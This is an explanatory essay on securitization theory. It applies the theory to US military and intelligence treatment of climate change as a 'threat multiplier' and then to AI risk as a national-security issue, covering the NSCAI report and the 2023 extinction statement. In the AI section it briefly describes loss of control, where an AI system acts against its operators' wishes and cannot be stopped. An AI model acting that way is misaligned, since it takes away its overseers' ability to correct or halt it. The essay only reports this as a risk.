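# Climate change as a national-security issue, and what it implies for AI risk

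## What it means to make something a security issue

Securitization is the process by which people come to accept an issue as a threat to survival that justifies measures outside ordinary politics. The international relations scholars Ole Wæver and Barry Buzan developed the idea in the 1990s at the Copenhagen Peace Research Institute, and their approach is called the Copenhagen School. Researchers have since applied it to terrorism, migration, HIV/AIDS and climate change.

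From 2007, US defence and intelligence agencies described climate change as a "threat multiplier", meaning that it makes existing dangers worse without being the sole cause of any of them. In 2025 the US government largely dropped the term. Some people who fear a catastrophe from artificial intelligence (AI) now present it as a national-security issue, in the hope of gaining similar access to power. Others warn that this will speed up the AI race between countries instead of restraining it.

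The disagreement is over what an advocate gains and risks by calling a problem a security threat. Buzan expected the security label to last in environmental debates because it signals danger and gives a problem priority in government. The risk is that the label also brings in the habits and institutions of security policy, so a campaign for lower emissions may produce a better-prepared army instead. As Wæver argued in *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995), the word "security" has long been associated with defence and the state, so whoever uses it gives the state a leading role and invites people to look for an enemy, usually abroad.

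### The Copenhagen School's account

Traditional security studies treated security as a condition that a country has if it can defend itself. In the 1980s many scholars wanted to widen the subject to include poverty, the environment and human rights. Wæver thought they still assumed that more security is always better, and that this assumption most needed questioning. He asked instead what happens when somebody calls something a security problem.

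Wæver drew on the philosopher J. L. Austin, who had observed that some sentences do something as well as describe something. A person who says "I promise", for example, makes a promise by saying it. Wæver argued that "security" works the same way. An official who calls a development a security issue claims a special right to use whatever means are needed to block it. Analysts can study that claim without settling whether the danger is real, and the size of a danger does not determine how governments treat it. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), an overview of the theory, gives the example of road accidents, which kill far more people each year than terrorists do. Most societies accept road accidents as a fact of life, but governments have used terrorism to justify wars and mass surveillance since 2001.

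Buzan, Wæver and Jaap de Wilde developed the idea into a full model in their 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*. In an invented example, an interior minister responds to a string of attacks on power stations by telling parliament that the state is in danger. She is a speaker with authority because people expect such warnings from someone in her office. The state is the referent object, the thing that the speaker describes as under threat and in need of protection. She claims that its survival is at stake, because a month without electricity would leave the country without a working government. As a way out, she proposes soldiers at the power stations and phone taps without a warrant. Parliament is her audience, the people who must accept the claim for it to succeed. If parliament accepts it, the police begin to take extraordinary measures, tapping phones in a way that the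 law forbade a week earlier.

*Towards a Theory of Securitization* (Stritzel, 2007) lists three conditions that, according to the Copenhagen School, help a claim about a security threat succeed: the speaker follows the usual pattern of security talk, the speaker holds a position of authority, and the alleged threat has features that make the claim easier to believe. Scientists and campaigners often lack the authority. *Extraordinary or Ordinary Emergency Measures* (Floyd, 2016) proposes calling their appeals securitizing requests, because they can ask a government to act on a threat but cannot act on it themselves or order anyone else to. The more common term, securitizing move, covers any attempt to present an issue as a threat to survival, whoever makes it and whether or not it succeeds.

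The audience is the weakest part of the model. Stritzel objects that researchers often cannot tell which of several audiences matters, or when it has been persuaded. He also asks how the model applies under a dictator, who may not need to persuade anybody. The difficulty is practical for climate change and AI, because voters, legislators and military planners are all possible audiences, and an argument that persuades one group may not persuade another.

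Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde placed every issue on a scale from non-political to political to securitized. Governments ignore non-political issues. When an issue is political, officials argue over it in public, spend money on it and follow the normal rules. When it is securitized, those rules no longer bind. An issue can move in either direction along the scale, and it can stop partway.

Wæver's example of a failed move comes from Eastern Europe. For decades, the communist governments there resisted unwanted change by declaring it a threat to the existing order, and this worked as long as the ruling elite united behind whoever made the declaration. By 1989, after years of economic failure, the elites had lost confidence in themselves. Nobody wanted to step forward and demand that the others fall in line, and the regimes collapsed from the centre.

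Desecuritization means moving an issue out of the security domain and back into ordinary political debate. Wæver's example is West Germany in the 1970s, when its leaders set out to reassure the Eastern governments about the status quo. A regime that felt safer had less excuse to treat trade, travel and talk of human rights as attacks on its existence. Wæver summed up the aim as "less security, more politics".

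He and his colleagues generally prefer desecuritization and regard it as the best long-run option for most issues, because they think security talk closes debate and gives more power to those who already have it. They acknowledge that securitization can be tactically attractive, for example as a way to win enough attention for environmental problems. Floyd, in *Security and the Environment* (2010), disputes the general preference because an issue that leaves the security domain may not enter ordinary politics. She argues that under President George W. Bush, the environmental problems that the previous administration had called security issues all but vanished from the government's agenda. Desecuritization can therefore lead to open debate or to neglect, and an advocate who hopes for open debate should have some reason to expect it.

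### What counts as success

Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde defined a successful securitization in more than one way, as Floyd shows by comparing passages of their 1998 book. In one passage, a securitization has three components: a threat to survival, emergency action, and effects on relations with others because somebody has broken free of the rules. In another, nobody has to adopt an emergency measure, as long as the speaker argues the threat in a way that makes breaking the rules legitimate. A few pages later, they say the audience decides whether a securitization has succeeded. Floyd reconciles the passages by separating three stages: the speaker makes a move, the issue is securitized when the audience accepts that move, and the securitization "succeeds" only once extraordinary measures follow.

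That last demand is the main point of dispute. Read strictly, it requires something like the doctrine of the German jurist Carl Schmitt, under which the executive alone decides that an emergency exists and what to do about it. Floyd replies that democracies now seldom behave like this. Instead, they pass a new law, grant a new emergency power, or assign existing security agencies a subject they had never handled, and she would count all of these as exceptional. An army that starts to plan for rising seas may therefore have done something exceptional by Floyd's standard, though not by the strict one.

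*What's at Stake in Securitising Climate Change?* (von Lucke, Diez and Wellmann, 2013) loosens the test further. Under its version, the threat need not be immediate or existential, and the measures need only be ones that people would not otherwise see as legitimate. By this test, von Lucke and colleagues reject the view that the securitization of climate change failed, which is what *From 'Securitization' of Climate Change to 'Climatization' of the Security Field* (Oels, 2012) concludes by the Copenhagen School's standard.

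Floyd wants to take the decision away from scholars altogether. In her version, a securitization is complete when someone identifies a threat that justifies a response, that person or a subordinate then changes what they do, and they justify the change by pointing to the threat. She drops the requirements that an audience approve and that the threat be existential.

Wæver has defended the stricter view by asking, fairly, how an observer would recognise security in its new forms if the exceptional form does not define it. Michael Williams has asked whether a string of minor regulations should count merely because officials used the word "security". The looser test is also difficult to apply, because it requires a guess about what people would have tolerated had nobody mentioned security. Floyd's test can at least be checked against written records. But an official can cite a threat to fund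 something the ministry wanted anyway, and Floyd accepts that this would also count. She calls it an agent-benefiting securitization, meaning one that serves the speaker and leaves the referent object no safer.

The looser tests fit climate change and AI better than the strict one, because much of what governments do about either consists of plans, offices, budgets and new rules under ordinary law. But meeting a looser test also means less. In all these versions, "success" means only that a government has taken up the issue as a matter of security, whether or not anyone has reduced the danger.

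### Threats and risks

Olaf Corry also thought that much of climate politics did not fit the emergency model, but he preferred to add a second concept, riskification, rather than broaden the concept of securitisation. *Securitisation and 'riskification'* (Corry, 2012) separates the direct causes of harm from the conditions that make harm possible. Security politics deals with the direct causes, while riskification covers the conditions. A town that suffers from arson can hunt the arsonist. It can also require fire doors and ban wooden stairwells, which makes sense whether or not anybody is planning to start a fire.

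Riskification is Corry's term for presenting an issue as a long-term risk to be reduced by precaution, rather than as an enemy or emergency to be defeated. His full definition, which Floyd quotes, describes programmes of permanent change that make the referent object (the thing to be protected) less vulnerable and better able to govern itself. Riskification therefore focuses more on strengthening that object than on fighting whatever threatens it.

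Von Lucke and colleagues distinguish threats from risks. A security threat is close, identifiable and deadly, as the Soviet Union seemed to the West, and the proper response is to eliminate it or defend against it. A risk is diffuse and uncertain, and people can only reduce it to a level they are willing to accept. In climate policy, the distinction matters for both mitigation, which reduces emissions, and adaptation, which reduces the harm climate change does. Someone who fears a war over water will want to deal with that war, while someone who considers what makes such wars likelier has a reason to cut emissions. With AI, a direct cause of harm might be a hostile state's cyberweapon, and a background condition that makes harm likelier might be developers' habit of releasing systems they cannot reliably control.

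Corry regards riskification as separate from securitization. Von Lucke and colleagues treat security and risk as two ends of one continuum, both within a broader concept of securitization. Floyd objects to Corry's separation because it has a scholar decide whether officials are "doing" security or risk, whatever the officials believe. She objects to the strict test of success for the same reason.

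The word a government uses for a threat is weak evidence of whether it treats the threat as a security issue. A government may call a nuclear terror plot a risk and respond with kidnapping and detention without trial, and von Lucke and colleagues would classify that response as security. Conversely, Methmann and Rothe (2012) examined global climate debates in *Politics for the day after tomorrow* and found that apocalyptic images rarely led to exceptional measures and instead supported routine risk management.

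The language of risk can also do harm. If the aim is a tolerable level of danger, somebody has to decide for whom it is tolerable, and von Lucke and colleagues observe that the rich countries that dominate the climate debate will not suffer first. Gradual changes to procedure attract less public scrutiny than an emergency decree. People can also come to see a group that officials label "at risk" as a danger itself.

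### Six kinds of security claim

Von Lucke and colleagues combine this contrast between two logics with a distinction between three levels of referent object: territorial (a state or region), individual (people and communities, wherever they live) and planetary (the earth and its ecosystems). This gives six kinds of claim, each with its own diagnosis and remedy.

Their scheme covers only climate change, and extending it to AI takes one adjustment. Its planetary level concerns the living planet, whereas people who fear the worst from AI usually want to protect humanity as a whole. Buzan and Wæver call securitization "macrosecuritization" when the thing to be protected is larger than a state. Hobson (2023), in *Existential security*, notes that this can be the planet or all of humanity.

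| Kind of claim | Invented climate sentence | Invented AI sentence | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Territorial security | "Drought is about to bring down the governments south of us, and we need troops ready for what follows." | "Our rival is months from an AI that can break our defences, and we have to get there first." | Climate: military readiness and intervention abroad. AI: a faster national programme, and measures to slow the rival. |
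| Territorial risk | "Rising seas could close our main naval base by 2050, so we should plan now for running the fleet without it." | "AI will make attacks on the power grid more likely every year, so operators must learn to run it by hand." | Scenario planning and sturdier bases, networks and institutions, over many years. |
| Individual security | "The families in this delta will have no drinking water by summer unless we move them." | "Patients are dying because hospitals trust a faulty diagnostic program. Switch it off today." | Direct help for the people in danger: aid and relocation, or withdrawal of the product. |
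| Individual risk | "Small farmers in dry regions face more failed harvests each decade and need insurance, early warnings and lower emissions." | "Office workers at the start of their careers face growing odds of losing out to AI and need retraining and income insurance." | Insurance, monitoring and stronger communities, together with long-term prevention. |
| Planetary security | "Carbon dioxide is already destroying the living world. Governments must halt new coal, oil and gas projects now." | "Nobody knows how to control a machine that outthinks all of humanity, so every country must stop building one." | An immediate worldwide halt to the dangerous activity. |
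| Planetary risk | "An economy that runs on fossil fuel makes irreversible damage likelier every decade, so tax carbon and pay for clean power." | "Each more capable generation of AI raises the odds of a mistake nobody can undo, so let no developer release one without outside tests." | Gradual reform of the activity itself through taxes, standards and precaution. |

The speakers in all six climate sentences are concerned with the same warming, but they ask for quite different things. In the territorial rows, the danger is mostly what people do once water and land run short, rather than the warming itself, so the speaker asks the government to prepare for those people and barely mentions emissions. In the individual rows, the physical effects of warming do the harm, and the money goes to water supplies, relocation and insurance. Lower emissions appear under individual risk as long-term prevention,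 and become the main demand only at the planetary level.

With AI, the remedies can work against each other. A country that trains more soldiers because it fears wars over water barely affects the climate, but a country that responds to a rival's AI by building its own faster adds to the activity that someone who treats AI as a planetary-security issue wants to end. Two people may both say that AI threatens survival, and each may see the other's policy as the danger.

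Von Lucke and colleagues find drawbacks at all three levels. Territorial claims win attention and bring in allies who would otherwise have ignored the subject, but they shift effort from the cause of warming to its consequences. Individual claims keep attention on the people who suffer most, but they can slide into territorial ones, because an official who hears that poor farmers will lose their land may start to think about migrants and failing states. Planetary claims are the least objectionable, but the researchers judge them perhaps the weakest politically, since the highest-emitting countries would have to do the most.

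The cells in the table describe tendencies, and a speaker can ask for more than one remedy at once. Von Lucke and colleagues place the 2007 report by CNA, a research organisation with roots in the US Navy, under territorial security. But according to Oels, the report's generals and admirals wanted to make mitigation a policy priority as well as to better prepare forces to intervene abroad.

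## How defence and intelligence agencies took up climate change, 1989 to 2024

American officials began to treat the environment as a security matter well before the term "threat multiplier" was in use. As the Cold War ended, Jessica Tuchman Mathews (1989) predicted in *Redefining Security* that the 1990s would demand a new definition of national security. She had served on the staff of the National Security Council, which advises the president, and now worked at the World Resources Institute, an environmental research group. She wrote that the concept had already widened in the 1970s to include international economics, because policies in dozens of other countries had come to affect the American economy. She wanted to widen it again to include resources, the environment and population.

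*Reading Old Magazines* (2009), a blog post from the Washington defence think tank CNAS, retells one of Mathews's examples, in which deforestation ruins soil, poor soil cuts harvests, and bad harvests weaken first an economy and then a government. Mathews asked the United States to count nature when measuring its economic health, to lead environmental negotiations, and to reform the State Department and the United Nations, none of which was a job for the armed forces.

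Sam Nunn, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, wanted to preserve the research establishment of the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the Central Intelligence Agency as the Soviet threat shrank, and to put it to work on environmental damage, according to a Roanoke Times editorial, *Environment/ Putting Up a Military Guard?* (1990). Military aircraft, ships, submarines and satellites would collect data on climate, air and water, partly during ordinary patrols. Civilian scientists would get access to military computers and to data that was usually secret, such as the thickness of polar ice. The editorial welcomed the idea but warned against make-work for military laboratories, and argued that environmental research money usually achieves more when it goes to people whose main job is the environment.

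Congress adopted Nunn's $200 million proposal, according to the political scientist Daniel Deudney, who thought it was muddled to link the environment to national security. The resulting law of November 1990 created the Strategic Environmental Research and Development Program. The programme was meant to give outside researchers data on global environmental change and to find private technology for cleaning up the military's waste. Geoffrey and David Dabelko reported in a 1995 survey for the Wilson Center that Congress had allocated more than $420 million to the programme from 1992.

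The Clinton administration added offices to deal with environmental issues. According to the Dabelkos, the Pentagon gained a deputy under secretary for environmental security in 1993, and the intelligence agencies set up a task force to find secret data that they could release to scientists. The National Security Council gained a directorate for global environmental affairs, and the State Department an under secretary for global affairs. Sherri Goodman, a lawyer who had overseen the nuclear weapons complex for Nunn's committee, was the first to hold the Pentagon post. Most of her work dealt with the military's own pollution. She oversaw the cleanup of closing bases and part of the destruction of chemical weapons, and helped the Russian navy deal with liquid waste from its old nuclear submarines.

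Goodman's office dealt with climate change as a possible restriction on fuel. Governments negotiated the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty to limit greenhouse gases, in 1997, and the Pentagon had to consider how limits would affect its planes, tanks and ships. In the podcast interview *'Threat Multiplier,' Climate, and the Military with Sherri Goodman* (McBrien, Goodman and Patja, 2024), Goodman recalled that nobody at the Pentagon was yet asking how a warmer world would affect national security. The question was still unanswered when she left government in 2001. Floyd found that the Bush administration largely dropped environmental security. In 2003 a Pentagon think tank released a scenario of climate catastrophe, which officials quickly played down.

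### The CNA Military Advisory Board

Goodman took the question to CNA, where she had become general counsel. In September 2006 she convened eleven retired three- and four-star generals and admirals as a Military Advisory Board. She told BuzzFeed News, in *Meet The Woman Whose Two-Word Catchphrase Made the Military Care About Climate*, that she knew them from the Pentagon and could just phone them. She asked each to look at the evidence even if they doubted it.

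Many on the board had at first doubted climate change. General Gordon Sullivan, a former Army chief of staff who chaired the board, told a House committee that he had joined as a sceptic (*Testimony of General Gordon R. Sullivan, USA (Ret.)*, 2007). Admiral Joseph Prueher, a former commander of US forces in the Pacific and ambassador to China, also joined as a sceptic. *Testimony of Admiral Joseph Prueher, USN (Ret.)* (2007) describes how the board separated what almost all scientists accepted, such as the rise in carbon dioxide and temperature, from what remained uncertain, chiefly the severity and form of the effects. These are the two men's own accounts, given while they were promoting the board's report, but they do explain why the report carried weight with politicians who ignored environmental groups.

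The board deliberated for eight months, hearing from scientists, business leaders and officials, and consulting intelligence professionals in Britain and the United States. CNA's staff wrote the report under the board's direction, according to a press release that Resilience republished as *Climate change poses serious threat to U.S. national security* (2007). The members looked 30 to 40 years ahead because, CNA explains, the military needs about that long to develop new capabilities. They asked what conditions climate change would produce around the world, how those conditions might affect American interests, and what the country should do.

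The board's members avoided the argument over certainty by reasoning as military planners. Sullivan told the others that if a commander waits for complete certainty, something bad will happen on the battlefield. Goodman compares this with Cold War planning, when the United States spent heavily to guard against a Soviet nuclear attack that it considered unlikely. She calls climate change a matter of risk management. The board's reasoning is therefore close to what Corry calls riskification, although the phrase that made the report famous contains the word "threat".

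The report appeared in April 2007 with four findings:

- Projected climate change is a serious threat to America's national security.
- It acts as a threat multiplier for instability in some of the world's most volatile regions.
- It will add to tensions even in stable regions.
- Climate change, national security and dependence on foreign energy are related problems.

According to CNA's summary, the officers feared that in parts of Africa, Asia and the Middle East, food production would fall, water would run short and large populations would move, until weak governments failed and extremists took advantage. American forces might then have to intervene, before or after a conflict. The board expected stable countries to face pressure to admit migrants and to need more disaster relief, as after Hurricane Katrina in 2005.

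Three of the generals described the danger at a meeting in May 2007, which the Wilson Center recorded in *National Security and the Threat of Climate Change* (2007). Charles Wald, who had assessed threats for the US command responsible for most of Africa, said drought had set farmers against herders in Darfur, in western Sudan. Lawrence Farrell argued that terrorists go where government is weak, so a drought that brings down a government can create a refuge for them.

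The board recommended that the government build climate change into its security and defence strategies, take a stronger role in stabilising the climate, and help poorer countries cope. It also wanted the Pentagon to use energy more efficiently and to assess the danger to its bases. Prueher added that the United States could not solve the problem alone and had to talk to China about it.

The phrase "threat multiplier" was Goodman's. She told BuzzFeed News that she suggested it one day "and it stuck". Military officers already used "force multiplier" for equipment that makes the same number of troops more effective, such as laser-guided bombs or satellite navigation. BuzzFeed's reporter suggests that they liked Goodman's phrase because it played on this term. In her 2024 speech *Moving From Climate Change as a ‘Threat Multiplier’ to Climate Action*, Goodman said that the phrase was meant to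 convey how climate change amplifies and accelerates other dangers.

The report was what Floyd calls a securitizing request, though it came from people with unusual authority. The board had to persuade Congress, and then the Pentagon.

### Laws, strategies and intelligence assessments

The timing helped because the Senate Armed Services Committee was about to draft its annual defence bill. Two of its members, the Republican John Warner and the Democrat Hillary Clinton, wrote the board's first recommendation into the bill. Their amendment required the Pentagon to consider climate change in its main strategy documents. Goodman regards this as the decisive step, because institutions take up a new idea only when it enters documents they have to produce anyway.

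Sullivan had also backed a bill for an intelligence study of climate change. The intelligence agencies completed one in June 2008, and Thomas Fingar, then their senior analyst, presented it to Congress. The agencies judged that climate change alone was unlikely to cause any state to fail before 2030, but would worsen poverty, social tension and weak government. From 2009, the director of national intelligence regularly included climate change in the annual threat assessment.

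The Pentagon's Quadrennial Defense Review of February 2010 was the first to address climate change directly, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Defense Department Says Climate Change is a Significant Threat to National Security* (2010). Inside Climate News' *U.S. Defense Review Boosts Case for National Climate Action* quotes the review as saying that climate change does not cause conflict by itself but may act as "an accelerant of instability". The Wilson Center's *Climate Change and Energy in Defense Doctrine* describes a meeting at which the Pentagon official Amanda Dory explained that she meant second-order effects. Warming changes harvests, water supplies and migration, and those changes can lead to violence.

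The Department of Defense's *Quadrennial Defense Review 2014* (2014) brought Goodman's phrase into the review, describing the effects of climate change as threat multipliers that would aggravate poverty, environmental damage, political instability and social tension abroad, conditions in which terrorism can grow. The Center for Climate & Security's *Climate Change and National Security in the 2014 Quadrennial Defense Review* (2014) reproduced the passage and urged politicians to start listening to the military. The Center, a research group that promotes the subject, was using the Pentagon's authority much as Goodman had used the generals'.

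CNA's board issued a second report that year with stronger wording. It described the effects of climate change as already "catalysts for conflict" in vulnerable regions, according to a briefing note from Climate Diplomacy (2020). Wald, who had contributed to both reports, told the *New York Times* that the earlier thinking had been that climate change "multiplied the significance of a situation", but that now it would be a direct cause of instability (quoted in *Promise and Peril*, a law-journal article). The claim of direct causation is harder to defend than the original one.

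Congress used similar language in the defence authorization act for 2018, which called climate change "a direct threat to the national security of the United States". The act ordered the Pentagon to list each service's ten most vulnerable bases. A Republican congressman tried to remove the provision, but the House voted to keep it by 234 to 185, with 46 Republicans in the majority. President Donald Trump signed the act in December 2017. Six days later his National Security Strategy omitted climate change from its list of threats. The intelligence agencies continued to mention it, and in 2019 their director, Dan Coats, told the Senate that environmental damage and climate change were likely to fuel social discontent and competition for resources.

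President Joe Biden went furthest with his executive order of January 2021, *Tackling the Climate Crisis at Home and Abroad*, which made climate considerations "an essential element" of foreign policy and national security. It also ordered a National Intelligence Estimate, the intelligence agencies' most authoritative kind of joint judgment. The estimate, published that October, covered the period to 2040. It predicted that countries would argue over who should cut emissions and how fast, that they would compete in the Arctic and over shared rivers, and that the poorest countries would suffer most. It named eleven countries of particular concern, including Afghanistan, Haiti, Iraq and Pakistan.

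Much of this estimate concerned the politics of responding to climate change, which the 2007 board had barely discussed. Cutting emissions can create security problems even as it reduces those caused by warming. For example, a government that depends on oil exports loses revenue if other countries stop buying oil, and a country that controls the minerals used in batteries gains influence.

By November 2024, climate change had become part of ordinary military planning. The Defense Science Board (2024), a committee that advises the Pentagon on technical questions, discussed a more accessible Arctic, uninhabitable parts of Africa, mass migration and the use of scarce resources as weapons. It also called for equipment that works in extreme conditions and for the military to reconsider where it puts its facilities. The Trump administration abandoned most of this approach within months.

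### The dispute at the United Nations

The same argument was less well received abroad. Britain arranged the UN Security Council's first debate on climate change for 17 April 2007, the day after CNA released its report. Margaret Beckett, the foreign secretary, chaired it. She used the board's work to support her case but did not want a military response, and said that "bombs and bullets" could not solve the problem.

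Many developing countries objected to holding the debate in the Security Council. Pakistan, speaking for the Group of 77, the main bloc of developing countries, accused the Council of encroaching on the work of other UN bodies. China said the Council lacked the expertise and excluded most of the countries that ought to take part. Pacific island states disagreed. Speaking for them, Papua New Guinea said the dangers they faced were no less serious than those facing nations threatened by guns and bombs.

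Germany raised the subject again in 2011. After a difficult negotiation with Russia and others, the Council agreed on a statement that the possible effects of climate change might, in the long run, aggravate existing threats to peace. The statement was close to the multiplier claim, but with three hedges. In 2017 the Council accepted a more specific version of the claim when it listed climate change among the causes of instability around Lake Chad.

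In December 2021, Ireland and Niger proposed a more general resolution, which asked the secretary-general to make the security risks of climate change a regular part of the UN's work to prevent conflict. It had 113 co-sponsors, and twelve of the fifteen Security Council members voted for it, but Russia vetoed it. India also voted against it, and China abstained.

Russia argued that the text assumed an automatic link between climate and conflict and would distract the Council from the real causes of wars. China doubted that the Council was the right forum and pointed to promises that rich countries had not kept. India's objection was mainly about power. Every country has a say in the UN climate negotiations, where rich states have accepted greater obligations because they caused most past emissions. In the Security Council, five permanent members can veto any decision, and the Council can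 impose sanctions or authorise force. India suspected rich countries of moving the subject to the Council so that they would have to give up less.

India's argument does not depend on whether warming causes wars, and it can be taken seriously even by those who doubt the motives of Russia, an oil and gas exporter. The dispute also shows why the audience matters so much in securitization theory. American legislators heard retired generals ask for better preparation, but an Indian diplomat heard a proposal to give more authority to a body where India had no veto.

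### What a multiplier would mean

Taken literally, "threat multiplier" means that climate change raises each country's risk in proportion to its existing level. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a fragile country has an 8% chance of civil war in any year and a stable one has a 0.2% chance. If warming multiplies risk by 1.5, the chances rise to 12% and 0.3%. If it instead adds one percentage point everywhere, they rise to 9% and 1.2%.

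| Country | Risk without warming | Risk if warming multiplies it by 1.5 | Risk if warming adds one point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fragile | 8% | 12% | 9% |
| Stable | 0.2% | 0.3% | 1.2% |
| Fragile, after reforms that halve its risk | 4% | 6% | 5% |

If warming multiplies existing risk, nearly all the extra danger falls on the fragile country, whose risk rises by four points while the stable country's rises by a tenth of a point. Reforms that halve the fragile country's original risk also halve warming's contribution, from four points to two. If warming instead adds a fixed amount of risk, the reforms leave its contribution unchanged, and the stable country has more reason to worry because its risk rises sixfold.

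In the same example, the fragile country's risk would fall from 12% to 8% without warming, so one can attribute a third of it to warming. But the risk would fall to 0.3% if the country became as stable as its neighbour, so one can attribute almost all of it to fragility. The two shares add up to more than the whole because the causes work together. This often causes confusion, because an analyst who says climate change contributed to a war and one who says bad government was the main cause may be describing the same facts.

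The CNA board said that warming would multiply instability in volatile regions and "add to tensions" in stable ones. It probably did not intend a mathematical distinction, and it gave no figure for either effect. The claim about volatile regions would be true whether the multiplier was 1.01 or 3. Almost nobody could disagree with a claim that vague, which helped it spread, but it gave planners little idea of how much climate change mattered compared with everything else.

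### What research on climate and conflict supports

Researchers had doubts about the link between the environment and conflict from the start. In the early 1990s the political scientist Thomas Homer-Dixon led case studies of developing countries where environmental conflict seemed most likely. According to the Dabelkos' summary, he found that scarcity of resources such as farmland and water could be a strong underlying cause of violence within countries, but few of his cases supported the idea that it caused wars between them. He also thought climate change would contribute little to conflict in the coming decades.

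Statistical studies made larger claims, and researchers argued over them for years. Hsiang, Burke and Miguel combined 60 studies in *Quantifying the Influence of Climate on Human Conflict* (2013). They estimated that conflict between groups becomes 14% more frequent when weather gets hotter or rainfall more extreme by one standard deviation, roughly the gap between a typical year and an unusual one. Buhaug and colleagues replied in 2014 that the studies measured too many different things to support one average, and that the choice of studies had affected the result.

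In *Climate as a risk factor for armed conflict*, Mach and colleagues (2019) tried to find out what researchers who disagreed about climate and conflict could agree on. They interviewed eleven experts with different views from several disciplines, then brought them together to discuss their judgments. All agreed that climate had affected organised armed conflict within countries. Their best estimates of how much of the past century's conflict risk it had influenced ranged from 3% to 20%. They ranked climate low among the possible causes, and considered poverty, weak states, inequality between groups and a recent history of violence much more important. They were also less certain about climate's influence than about that of any other cause.

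If those percentages represent risk that would not otherwise have existed, they correspond to a multiplier of about 1.03 to 1.25, well below the 1.5 in the invented example. The figures also include natural variation in the weather, so the part due to human-caused warming must be smaller.

The experts expected climate's influence on conflict to grow. They put the chance of a substantial climate-driven increase in conflict risk at 13% with 2°C of warming above pre-industrial levels, and at 26% with 4°C. The 26% figure is more than five times their estimate for the warming so far. But these are structured opinions about conditions nobody has observed, and even at 4°C the experts considered a substantial increase less likely than not.

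Syria became the best-known case. *Climate change in the Fertile Crescent and implications of the recent Syrian drought* (Kelley et al., 2015) concluded that human influence on the climate had made a drought as severe as Syria's in 2007 to 2010 two to three times more likely. The paper cited an estimate that as many as 1.5 million people then moved from farms to the edges of cities. The uprising followed in 2011.

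Selby, Dahi, Fröhlich and Hulme (2017), in *Climate change and the Syrian civil war revisited*, disputed every link in this chain. They found no clear evidence that human-caused warming had contributed to the drought. They put the migration at 40,000 to 60,000 families, far fewer people than the usual figure implied, and noted that the government had removed fuel subsidies at about the same time, which would have hurt farmers even without a drought. They also found no solid evidence that the migrants had played a notable part in the first protests. Kelley and colleagues defended their analysis. The drought was real, but the security argument depends most on the last link, from migration to revolt, which is the weakest.

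Wald's example of Darfur has a similar problem. Kevane and Gray (2008), in *Darfur: rainfall and conflict*, found that rainfall there dropped around 1970 but did not decline further. A drier climate may have made the region more vulnerable, but it cannot easily explain why large-scale fighting began three decades later, in 2003.

Researchers may also have looked for a link between climate and conflict mostly where they expected to find one. *Sampling bias in climate–conflict research* (Adams, Ide, Barnett and Detges, 2018) showed that studies concentrate on places that already have violence and that are convenient to study, such as former British colonies. Countries that suffered droughts and stayed peaceful receive less attention, although studying them might reveal how to avoid conflict.

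The most authoritative recent review is the 2022 report on impacts and adaptation by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science. The IPCC concluded with high confidence that factors other than climate are the main drivers of existing civil conflicts. It also found that extreme weather had made conflicts slightly longer, more severe or more frequent in some regions, though the statistical association was weak. It expected drought in particular to have a growing effect at higher levels of warming.

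There is reasonable support for the modest version of the multiplier claim, that climate can make violence within already troubled countries somewhat more likely, and the effect may grow. The evidence gives much less support to Wald's later claim that climate change is a direct cause of instability, or to predictions of wars between states over water. It also covers only part of what worried the Pentagon, since flooding at naval bases is a problem for the Navy whether or not drought causes civil wars.

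The political scientist Joshua Busby argued in *It's Time We Think beyond "Threat Multiplier" to Address Climate and Security* (2020) that the phrase had served its purpose. In 2007 it established that climate and security were connected, and it protected its users from the charge of environmental determinism, the belief that climate produces violence by itself. Research had since advanced, he wrote, and the description of the risk and the proposed remedies had to change too. Even *Climate Change as a “Threat Multiplier”*, a sympathetic history by Goodman and Baudu, describes the term as debated, though it credits the term with setting the baseline for how people discuss the subject.

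Busby tried to supply the missing detail in his 2022 book, *States and Nature*, by comparing countries that faced similar hazards but fared differently. Drought struck both Somalia and Ethiopia in 2011, for example, but only Somalia had a famine, which killed about a quarter of a million people. Ethiopia had a government able to deliver food, a programme that already supported poor rural households, and better access for foreign aid. Somalia's government controlled little of its territory, and the armed group al-Shabaab kept many aid agencies out of the areas it held. The comparison suggests specific measures that planners could fund before the next drought, such as food reserves, rural support payments and agreements on access for aid workers.

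## How AI risk entered national-security policy, 2018 to 2026

People who call AI a security issue may mean any of three dangers. The first is misuse, such as an attacker using AI to break into a power company's network or design a pathogen. The second is that a rival country, usually China, builds better AI first and gains military and economic power from it. The third is loss of human control, where an AI system acts against the wishes of the people who run it and they cannot stop it.

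AI misuse and a rival's lead in AI fit the work of defence and intelligence agencies, because each involves an adversary to watch and deter. Loss of control over an AI system may involve no adversary, since it could start in an American company that means no harm. The obvious precaution is for that company to slow down, but an official who fears a rival's lead is very unlikely to ask for that. An agency can therefore work seriously on AI security and still leave out the danger that most worries people who fear a catastrophe.

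### The National Security Commission on AI

Climate change reached the Pentagon's strategy documents after Sherri Goodman recruited retired officers to make the case, but AI needed no such campaign. In August 2018 Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in its annual defence authorization act, and asked it how the United States should develop AI for its security and defence. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, chaired the fifteen-member commission, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defence, was vice-chair.

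In its final report, of March 2021, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence warned that "America is not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era". The commissioners saw China as the main threat and thought it could overtake the United States in AI within a decade. They also described attackers who would use AI for disinformation, hacking and biological weapons. They presented these as threats to the United States, its allies and its democratic way of life.

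To meet this threat, the commissioners wanted the armed forces to be "AI-ready" by 2025, civilian funding for AI research to double each year until it reached $32 billion in 2026, and American chip technology to stay at least two generations ahead of China's. They considered loss of control mainly as a battlefield accident, in which automated weapons escalate a crisis before anyone can intervene. They asked the US government to affirm that only humans may authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and to seek the same promise from Russia and China, but they opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons.

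Executives from Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and Google sat on the commission, and their companies stood to sell much of what it wanted the government to buy. This conflict of interest is a reason to read its spending figures with care, but it does not show that the commissioners were wrong about China.

### The extinction statement and Bletchley Park

In 2023, scientists and company executives brought the risk of losing control of AI to the attention of heads of government. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose research underlies today's AI systems, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three of the leading developers.

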